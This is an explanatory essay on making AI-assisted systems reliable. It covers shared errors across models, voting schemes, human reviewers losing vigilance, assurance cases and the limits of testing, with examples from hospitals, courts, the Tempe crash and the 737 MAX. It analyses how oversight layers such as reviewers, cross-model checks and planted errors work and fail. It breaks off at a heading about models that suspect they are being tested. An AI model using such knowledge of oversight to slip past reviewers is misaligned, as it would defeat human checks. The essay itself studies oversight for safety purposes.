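Multiple-choice questions can hide errors that models share, because a few models will guess correctly even when none of them knows the answer. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen asked 79 of these questions again without the options, every model missed the same 10. Most real tasks don't come with a list of options.

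Chen uses a simple model of shared failure that resembles the calculation for two protection channels. Suppose that all models fail on a share h of the questions, and that each fails independently with probability a on the rest. The chance that all of m models are wrong is

h + (1 − h) × aᵐ

If h is 5% and a is 20%, one model is wrong 24% of the time, three are all wrong 5.8% of the time and ten are all wrong 5.0% of the time, so adding models beyond the first few helps little.

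A related formula converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent votes. With n judges and an average correlation r between their errors, that number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. A thousand models with the same correlation would be worth about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors were independent.

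Designers also have to weigh diversity against accuracy. When Chen let three models of unequal quality vote, they did worse on average than the best one alone, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the models were similar in quality, a mixed group did about 2.7 percentage points better than repeated answers from the best model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, similarly found that pairing checkers from different model families hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. The researchers paired 15 models and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different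 families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A developer who picks a second checker only because another company made it may gain very little.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and both also accept that it is smaller, they must share an error, because the two statements can't both be true. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because it can't distinguish them from cases where both models are right.

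### A million steps without an error

Despite these results, voting has worked extremely well on at least one long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

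The researchers gave each move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model for its time. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

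If the right answer has a probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to lead by k votes is

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves, this gives the following results.

| Lead required | Wrong decisions | Chance of finishing the puzzle without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
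| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The real system completed every move correctly. All the additional reliability came from how the researchers used the model.

The formula assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent, and the task made this nearly true. The instructions contained the strategy, so no step depended on an insight that every call might miss. Each prompt contained all the information needed for the move, and answers were short enough for software to compare exactly. Errors were therefore mostly slips that a fresh attempt was unlikely to repeat. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. This is limited evidence, because with around ten errors per run, a modest tendency to repeat them could easily have gone unnoticed.

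Some errors did repeat in the full run, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues counted replies that the filter would have rejected, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies may have been essential, because a persistent error on one move would have made the whole solution wrong.

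Voting fails when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong one has 60%, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2% with a lead of ten. The result also depends on whether the wrong answers coincide, which *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) examines for votes with a fixed number of samples. If four of ten answers are right, the right answer wins when the other six are all different but loses when they are all the same.

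Repeated sampling helps least when every attempt lacks the same information. If an allergy is missing from a patient's record, ten summaries of that record will all leave it out. Many tasks also can't obviously be divided into small steps that each have one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and they leave open which important problems people can break up in the same way.

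### Removing a shared source of error

The benefit of removing an error source from a redundant system depends mainly on whether the source makes the channels fail together. The two protection channels described earlier each fail once in 10,000 demands and share 5% of their failures. The table compares removing the shared failures with removing all the others.

| Failures removed from both channels | One channel fails, per billion demands | Both fail, per billion demands |
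|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 5,009 |
| The shared 5% | 95,000 | 9 |
| The other 95% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Removing the shared source of error makes the pair of channels more than 500 times as reliable, even though it hardly improves either channel alone. Removing all the other sources makes each channel 20 times as reliable but barely changes the reliability of the pair. An engineer who tested the channels one at a time would therefore choose to remove the other sources, which is the wrong repair for the pair.

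The programs written by coding agents show the same pattern with real faults. Judging by the figures Ron and colleagues published, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, apparently because of the circle mistake. One of those 18 was also the worst program, with about 10,000 further failures that voting almost always corrected. We can use these figures to calculate what two different repairs would achieve, assuming they introduced no new faults.

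| Repair | Average failures, one program | Average failures, three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 387 | 131 |
| Correct the shared mistake in all 18 programs | 230 | About 0.03 |
| Correct everything else in the worst program | 178 | 131 |

The second repair looks better for single programs but gives no benefit to voting groups of three. The first repair makes those groups thousands of times more reliable, at least on these million tests.

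Hallucinations can vary between attempts or be shared by several models. If a model's guesses at a person's birthday vary, several attempts will disagree and expose the problem. Removing such guesses would greatly improve a single model but add little to a system that already declines to answer when its attempts disagree. If a falsehood appears often in every developer's training text, several models may repeat it and outvote a model that answers correctly. Removing that source of error could help a voting system more than a single model. A developer can tell which kind of hallucination is more common by recording the questions that the models get wrong together. An average hallucination rate doesn't show this.

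A fix can also create a new source of error that redundant components share. Suppose a hospital runs two AI assistants and asks a pharmacist to decide whenever they disagree. Each assistant is wrong on 2% of questions, and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 0.04%. To reduce hallucination, the hospital connects both to the same drug database. Each assistant is now wrong on only 1% of questions, but half of those errors come from mistakes in the database, which mislead both assistants in the same way. Both are therefore wrong on about 0.5% of questions, more than 12 times as often as before. On most of those questions they give the same wrong answer, so the hospital doesn't ask the pharmacist to decide.

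## People as the safeguard

People are useful safeguards because they can recognise that something is wrong without a rule that defines it. A pharmacist can decide when two AI assistants disagree about a dose, a nurse can question an answer before giving the drug, and a safety driver can take control of a test car. But how many errors people catch depends on how closely they look, and they may look less closely as the AI improves.

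### What a reviewer needs

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, know better than the AI, have time to check, and still be able to change what happens. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about 66% of errors.

Whether people notice a machine's errors depends on their attention. Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely because it usually works, and automation bias means accepting its advice without checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which explained both as results of how people divide their limited attention. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A summary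 that silently leaves out an allergy leads to the second kind of mistake.

Even a reviewer who looks closely may not know the right answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists accept wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more to AI when an answer is harder to check.

If the hospital assistant answers ten questions an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, one pharmacist can't check every answer. Newer models can also make checking slower. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The newer models gave more citations per document and cited less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify.

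A correct objection can also come too late. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built to check clinicians' decisions. In early tests, the tool ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back, so Penda moved the check earlier. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review is a formality if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

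### When visible errors become rare

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in 10,000 and a reviewer catches 80% of them. Developers then reduce the wrong answers to 25. The reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, checks less carefully and catches only 20%, so 20 wrong answers still get through, the same number as before.

| | Before the improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 25 (0.25%) |
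| Share that the reviewer catches | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong answers caught | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that get through | 20 (0.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |

The model makes a quarter as many errors as before, but patients are no safer. The improvement looks even larger to the reviewer because she doesn't see the errors she misses. She used to find 80 errors and now finds 5, so the model seems 16 times better to her. Kasneci and Kasneci call the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". They argue that it grows with every satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

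These numbers are invented, and how much vigilance real reviewers lose would have to be measured. If the reviewer's catch rate fell only to 60%, 10 wrong answers would get through and the risk would halve. Complacency can also cancel only a limited amount of improvement. A reviewer who misses 20% of errors can at worst miss all of them, which is five times as many, so cutting the model's errors by more than a factor of five always reduces the number that get through. A reviewer who misses only 1% could become a hundred times worse, so systems with very good reviewers have the most to lose from complacency.

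Removing hallucinations could make a reviewer less likely to catch other kinds of error. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 60 contain inventions and 40 omit something. A reviewer who catches 90% of the inventions and half of the omissions lets 26 errors through. If the inventions disappear and she still catches half of the omissions, 20 get through. But if she becomes less suspicious and catches only 35% of the omissions, 26 get through again. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, takes little comfort from fewer hallucinations. In an interview with Axios for *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), he compared the remaining errors to the hidden part of an iceberg.

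### Trials with wrong advice

Researchers have repeatedly given professionals wrong AI advice to see whether they would catch it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

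| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

AI training doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,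 compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

A remedy for hallucination can make wrong answers harder to resist. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a retrieval tool that cites its sources. 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their minds. When the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small,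 and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with seemingly supportive citations may also have been harder. But the difference is large, and retrieval systems usually show citations so that people can check the answers.

None of these studies directly tests what happens when errors become rare. The planted errors affected 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. A person who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one once a month, so the trials may understate complacency. They may also overstate the harm, since researchers chose the errors and no patient was at risk.

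There was less harm in a trial where the AI erred less often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, or a tenth, the outcome met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. The share would be higher if it covered only pathologists who had been right without help, since only they had a correct diagnosis to lose. The AI corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, and diagnoses became less accurate after AI assistance in only 32 readings.

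Doctors can also appear less prone to copying an AI in ordinary practice than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether software could distinguish notes by doctors who had received an AI's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. The software did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the test could easily miss an occasional case where a doctor copied a serious mistake.

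### The safety driver in Tempe

The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was there to take over when the software failed. She had been on shift for only about 45 minutes and was watching a video on her phone, according to TTNews. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, so she was looking down for most of the time that the software detected the pedestrian but misjudged her path.

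The operator was the last layer of protection because the Volvo's own braking was switched off. She had a steering wheel and brakes, would presumably have recognised a person crossing the road, and would have had several seconds to react if she had been watching. She was not paying attention, which investigators called automation complacency. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which draws on several investigations of automated vehicles, concludes that safety drivers in general are prone to complacency. A safety driver who has to intervene once a day gets far less practice than one who has to intervene every few minutes, but needs to react just as quickly.

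### Invented cases in court

A lawyer should easily catch an invented court citation by looking up the case, which is a professional duty, and can delete the citation before filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers still relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, notes that their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

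By 17 May 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 1,455 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had 2,334 by late November. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), so they are not all failures of professional review. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. His database therefore leaves out inventions that nobody caught, and we can't calculate a catch rate from it.

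New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. Recent figures may rise, because he continues to find older cases. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The use of AI in legal work has been growing, so a fall in invented citations suggests that complacency has not offset the improvement in the models, at least for errors that a court can detect with a search.

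People may be less likely to catch errors that take more work to detect. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyers who filed it admitted revising it with AI without verifying the citations. Their correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A search for invented quotations would now find nothing, but the brief still misstated the law. The defendants noticed because opponents in court have a strong reason to read each other's work critically. A patient reading a discharge letter usually lacks the training and records to do the same.

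### The AI as a second channel

In the arrangements discussed so far, the AI does the work and a person checks it. Nelu Radpour of Florida State University argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) that AI should be judged as an extra check on people. Radpour is responding to a benchmark whose creators considered current models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a person and an AI both look for hazards, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it.

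A researcher who spots 80% of hazards misses 20%. Adding an AI that spots 70% reduces the misses to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, the AI reduces the misses from 50% to 15%. Radpour expects the AI's errors to differ from the researcher's because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency.

The calculation assumes that the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently and that she acts on every warning. Radpour acknowledges that people may defer to the AI, which makes their errors coincide. In his example, deference would have to cut the researcher's own detection rate from 80% to 33% before the pair did worse than she would alone. Ignored warnings matter more. If she acted on only one warning in five, the pair would miss about 17% of hazards.

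The figures that Chanda and colleagues published for CORA are detailed enough to test both assumptions.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The doctors and CORA, the AI advising them, were both wrong on 44 decisions, even though the doctors had answered before they saw its advice. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 27. Some questions were evidently hard for both, just as some problems are hard for programs written by different people. Even so, if the doctors had always chosen the right answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have been wrong only 6% of the time. With CORA's help they were actually wrong 17% of the time, mostly because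 they didn't know when to trust it. That was better than the 29% they got wrong alone, but worse than CORA's 12.5% alone.

Other medical trials have similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave randomly chosen doctors access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises this trial and two later ones. In the later trials, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone. The counts from the lung pathology trial imply that assisted pathologists were right in about 91% of readings, while the AI was right in about 98%. Radpour cites studies in which people and AI together outperformed either alone, when the people and the AI made different errors and people's trust matched the AI's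 accuracy.

Human review can still be worthwhile when the AI is more accurate on average. The pathologists' review would be valuable if it stopped the few AI errors that would do the most harm, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether it did. But a hospital can't assume that having a doctor review an AI's answers will improve them, because a doctor who is wrong more often than the AI will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

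Penda's clinics have tried the arrangement Radpour recommends. The clinician does the work, and the AI checks it in the background. A green mark means the AI found no problems, a yellow bell marks advice, and a red warning must be read before the clinician can continue. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or for OpenAI, the model's maker, compared 39,849 visits with and without the newer tool. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with it. The share of visits in which the clinician's first entries set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings instead of growing careless.

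In a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at the same clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) found better records but no clear benefit for patients. Clinicians with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Failures were too rare for the trial to rule out a modest benefit.

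The trial also shows that this pair loses most of its potential when clinicians don't follow sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely sound and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the warnings and partly followed another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Perfecting the AI's advice would correct at most a small share of the warnings, so Penda could probably gain more by finding out why clinicians set sound advice aside.

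### Keeping reviewers alert

A review process can be designed in several ways to make people check more carefully. For example, the reviewer can decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and deciding first also preserves some of the independence that Radpour's calculation depends on. However, the reviewer then has to do the whole task, so using AI saves much less time. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people should justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. Explanations written by the AI are less dependable, because they help when they make an answer easy to verify but can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

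Another approach directs people's attention to doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had received AI training. They judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested both aids together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the other models were unlikely to share an error that a researcher had planted. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and might make the doctor less careful.

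Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert in daily work. In the invented example, the improved model gives 25 wrong answers in 10,000. If the hospital secretly added 75 more, the reviewer would again face an error rate of 1%. If she went back to catching 80%, 5 of the 25 genuine errors would get through instead of 20. The hospital would also learn her catch rate, which it can't otherwise measure without a second, more thorough review. If she missed a planted error, software would have to withdraw it before it reached a patient. The planted errors would also need to resemble real ones, including omissions, since a reviewer who is good at spotting invented doses may still overlook a missing allergy.

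## Showing that the whole system is safe

A hospital could have a better model, a dose check and an alert pharmacist and still not know whether its patients are safe enough. Each safeguard works only under certain conditions, so somebody has to show that together they keep the risk below an agreed limit. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

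### From hazards to an assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process for critical systems, such as flight controls, into eight steps. For the hospital's drug assistant, the engineers would do roughly the following:

1. Describe the ward, including the patients, staff, records and other software.
2. State what the assistant must achieve there, such as giving the right dose for a particular drug and patient.
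3. Look for hazards (hazard analysis).
4. Write safety requirements that limit how often each hazard may occur and list the faults that the system must survive.
5. Check that these requirements would deal with all the hazards (requirements validation).
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and check that it meets the requirements (verification).
8. Put the reasoning and the evidence together in an assurance case.

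Engineers usually repeat the steps several times, because each new safeguard can bring new hazards.

In HAZOP, a method of hazard analysis, a team considers what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. On the ward, a wrong answer could cause an overdose, a late one could delay treatment, and an absent warning could expose a patient to a drug she is allergic to. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extra prompts for AI, such as "is a lie" and "is biased". A team that asked only about invented facts would miss the delay and the absent warning. No set of prompts guarantees a complete list of hazards, so the result depends on the team's skill and experience.

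An assurance case starts from one main claim, for example that the assistant contributes to a dangerous prescription less than once in a million uses. Smaller claims support it, and each needs evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely gives a dangerous answer | Tests on a random sample of real questions | The developer updates the model |
| The dose check blocks every dose above the maximum | A proof, and tests with the hospital's drug list | Somebody enters a weight in the wrong units |
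| The pharmacist catches most other dangerous answers | The share of planted errors that she catches | She has less time at night |
| Staff use the assistant only for adult patients | Access records | A children's ward starts using it |

Removing hallucination strengthens only the first of the four claims. Bloomfield and Rushby want the whole argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no realistic new information would overturn it. Reviewers should therefore look for entries to add to the last column.

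### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had new software called MCAS. When the aircraft's nose seemed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

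The sensor was faulty, but the software met its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore attribute the crashes to a failure of requirements validation, because Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a single faulty sensor. They write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the step that checks software against its safety requirements.

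According to Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), Boeing knew that one bad sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, but discounted the danger because of several assumptions. It assumed that a malfunction would move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 units, and that pilots could counter this just by pulling on the control column. It also assumed that pilots would reset the stabiliser after each movement, so a second malfunction would be no worse than the first. But if they did not fully reset it, the movements added up.

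The pilots did not react as Boeing expected. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, said the crews had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time", according to Flight Safety Foundation. The *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* concludes that Boeing's hazard assessment had not adequately considered how these alerts could affect the pilots' response.

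The assumptions also affected the design, because aircraft engineers choose safeguards based on how severe they judge a failure to be. Satcom Guru argues that a rating of "hazardous" would have led Boeing to use the flight computer's existing second processor to check the first.

The FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. These requirements limit the effect of a false reading, whatever its cause, whereas a more reliable sensor would have made false readings rarer.

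### What the standards require

Engineers in many industries follow published standards for this process. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares three of the five standards listed below.

| Standard | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety functions in many industries | Stricter failure limits where more risk depends on the function |
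| ISO 26262 (2018) | Electronics and software in road vehicles | Hazards caused by malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Driving functions, including automated ones | Hazards caused by incomplete requirements or technical limits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Applying the two standards above to machine learning |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | A safety case for the whole vehicle |

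Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. MCAS shows why this isn't enough. ISO 21448 fills part of the gap by covering dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a car missing a pedestrian because its sensors are too weak. It directs developers to keep reducing the number of unknown dangerous situations until the remaining risk is reasonable. This assumes that they can find enough of those situations before the car goes on sale, which Koopman doubts for systems that face many kinds of rare surprises.

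UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, because many risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. However, it leaves the writers of the safety case to define how much risk is acceptable, so how safe a vehicle must be to meet the standard depends on their definition.

Driverless operation also adds requirements that a human used to meet without being told. A pilot is supposed to stay on the ground in extreme weather. A driverless car has to recognise when conditions are outside its limits and respond safely. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded on a street after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. A hazard analysis of one car and its software could easily miss this hazard.

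### What testing can show

Testing looks like a simpler way to demonstrate safety, and for modest targets it can work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far it goes. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the engineers start with no opinion about what that rate is. If the program runs for n hours without failing, then

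chance of another t hours without failure = n ÷ (n + t)

A program that has run for n hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another n without one. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further 10,000 is 9%, and the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours, the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, engineers would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. This would take more than 110,000 years, or over a century with 1,000 copies running day and night.

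This result assumes that the program doesn't fail during the n hours. If it fails once in that time and nobody repairs it, the whole fraction is squared, and the chance of another n hours without failure drops from 50% to 25%.

A target of one failure in 1,000 uses takes far fewer tests, but the tests still have to meet several conditions. The engineers must draw the cases at random from real use. The grader must judge each answer correctly, which is hard when testing a medical assistant because the grader can also overlook an omission. Real use must also stay the same as it was during the tests. If a hospital tests an assistant on adults and the children's ward then starts using it, the results no longer apply.

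### Confidence that comes from the design

Airliners meet a far stricter standard than any test could establish because engineers also know how the parts work and have checked them for faults. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation can include this knowledge as a credit of b hours, as though the program had already run that long without failing:

chance of another t hours without failure = (b + n) ÷ (b + n + t)

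For engineers to have even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure after 1,000 hours of testing, they need prior confidence equivalent to another 999,000 hours of testing, so nearly all of their confidence has to come from sources other than the test.

A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts with the engineers' confidence that the design contains no dangerous faults at all. Call this probability c. If the design does have a fault, the method assumes whichever failure rate λ gives the worst prediction. The chance of another t good hours after n good ones is then at least the lowest value, over all λ, of

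[c + (1 − c) × e^(−λ(n + t))] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × e^(−λn)]

The denominator is the probability of passing the test, and the numerator is the probability of passing it and then running for t more hours. The results depend strongly on c.

| Confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Chance of another n hours | Chance of another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least 48% | At least 16% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
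| 95% | At least 99% | At least 96% |

Engineers who are 95% confident can expect ten times as many failure-free hours as they have tested. They could have claimed a 95% chance of this before any testing, so most of the assurance still comes from the design.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with bootstrapping, in which engineers justify one period of use at a time. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which requires only 10,000 hours of testing. If those flights go well, they justify a million hours in the second year, and after three more tenfold steps the fleet can fly a billion. Koopman objects that early passengers bear more risk, although he accepts the method when engineers have good reason for their initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the early risk is acceptable if it starts below a tolerable limit.

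Littlewood and Strigini were more pessimistic. They argued in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours for complex software before it had seen a great deal of use, and that a good record with a development method rarely justifies that much confidence in a new program. The safety record of airliners since then suggests that careful development works, but that evidence came only after the aircraft had flown.

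Nobody understands very well how a trained model works, so the engineers' situation is at best close to the one in the top row of the table. Because they have little confidence in the design, they depend almost entirely on tests, which can support only modest claims.

### Evidence after a fix

Suppose a model has run for a million hours without a dangerous failure, and its developer retrains it to hallucinate less. If the new version were certain to be at least as safe as the old one, the chance of a dangerous failure in the next 10,000 hours would be about 1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that retraining changed the model so much that the old record no longer applies. Even after the new version has run for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, this doubt raises the estimated chance of one in the next 10,000 hours to about 10%, although the retraining may have made the model safer.

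Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, because it may introduce a fault far worse than the one it removes. They think the only way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Physical structures can have the same problem, since strengthening one part sometimes shifts the strain onto another part that was not designed for it.

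A developer might argue that all its earlier updates went well. If there were n of them, each with the same unknown chance of success, the estimated chance that the next one also succeeds is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If all ten updates so far have been good, the next one has an estimated 92% chance of being good. To raise that to 99.9%, the developer would need 998 good updates in a row. The estimate also requires the updates to be alike, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

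AI developers do rely on a model's similarity to earlier ones. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) lists "experience with prior models" as a type of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company presented its alignment risk assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", or change from earlier assessments. Relying on similarity is reasonable when the models resemble each other in the ways that matter, but the developer has to show that they do.

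In the hospital's assurance case, the update weakens the evidence for the first claim and may also affect the third, since the pharmacist has learned to spot the old model's mistakes. New hallucination tests restore only part of the lost evidence, so the hospital would also have to test again for omissions, misread requests and every other hazard on its list. The proof of the dose check remains valid because the check doesn't depend on how the model works. Evidence about simple, separate safeguards stays valid longer than evidence about the model, which is a strong practical reason to have them.

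### Models that suspect a test

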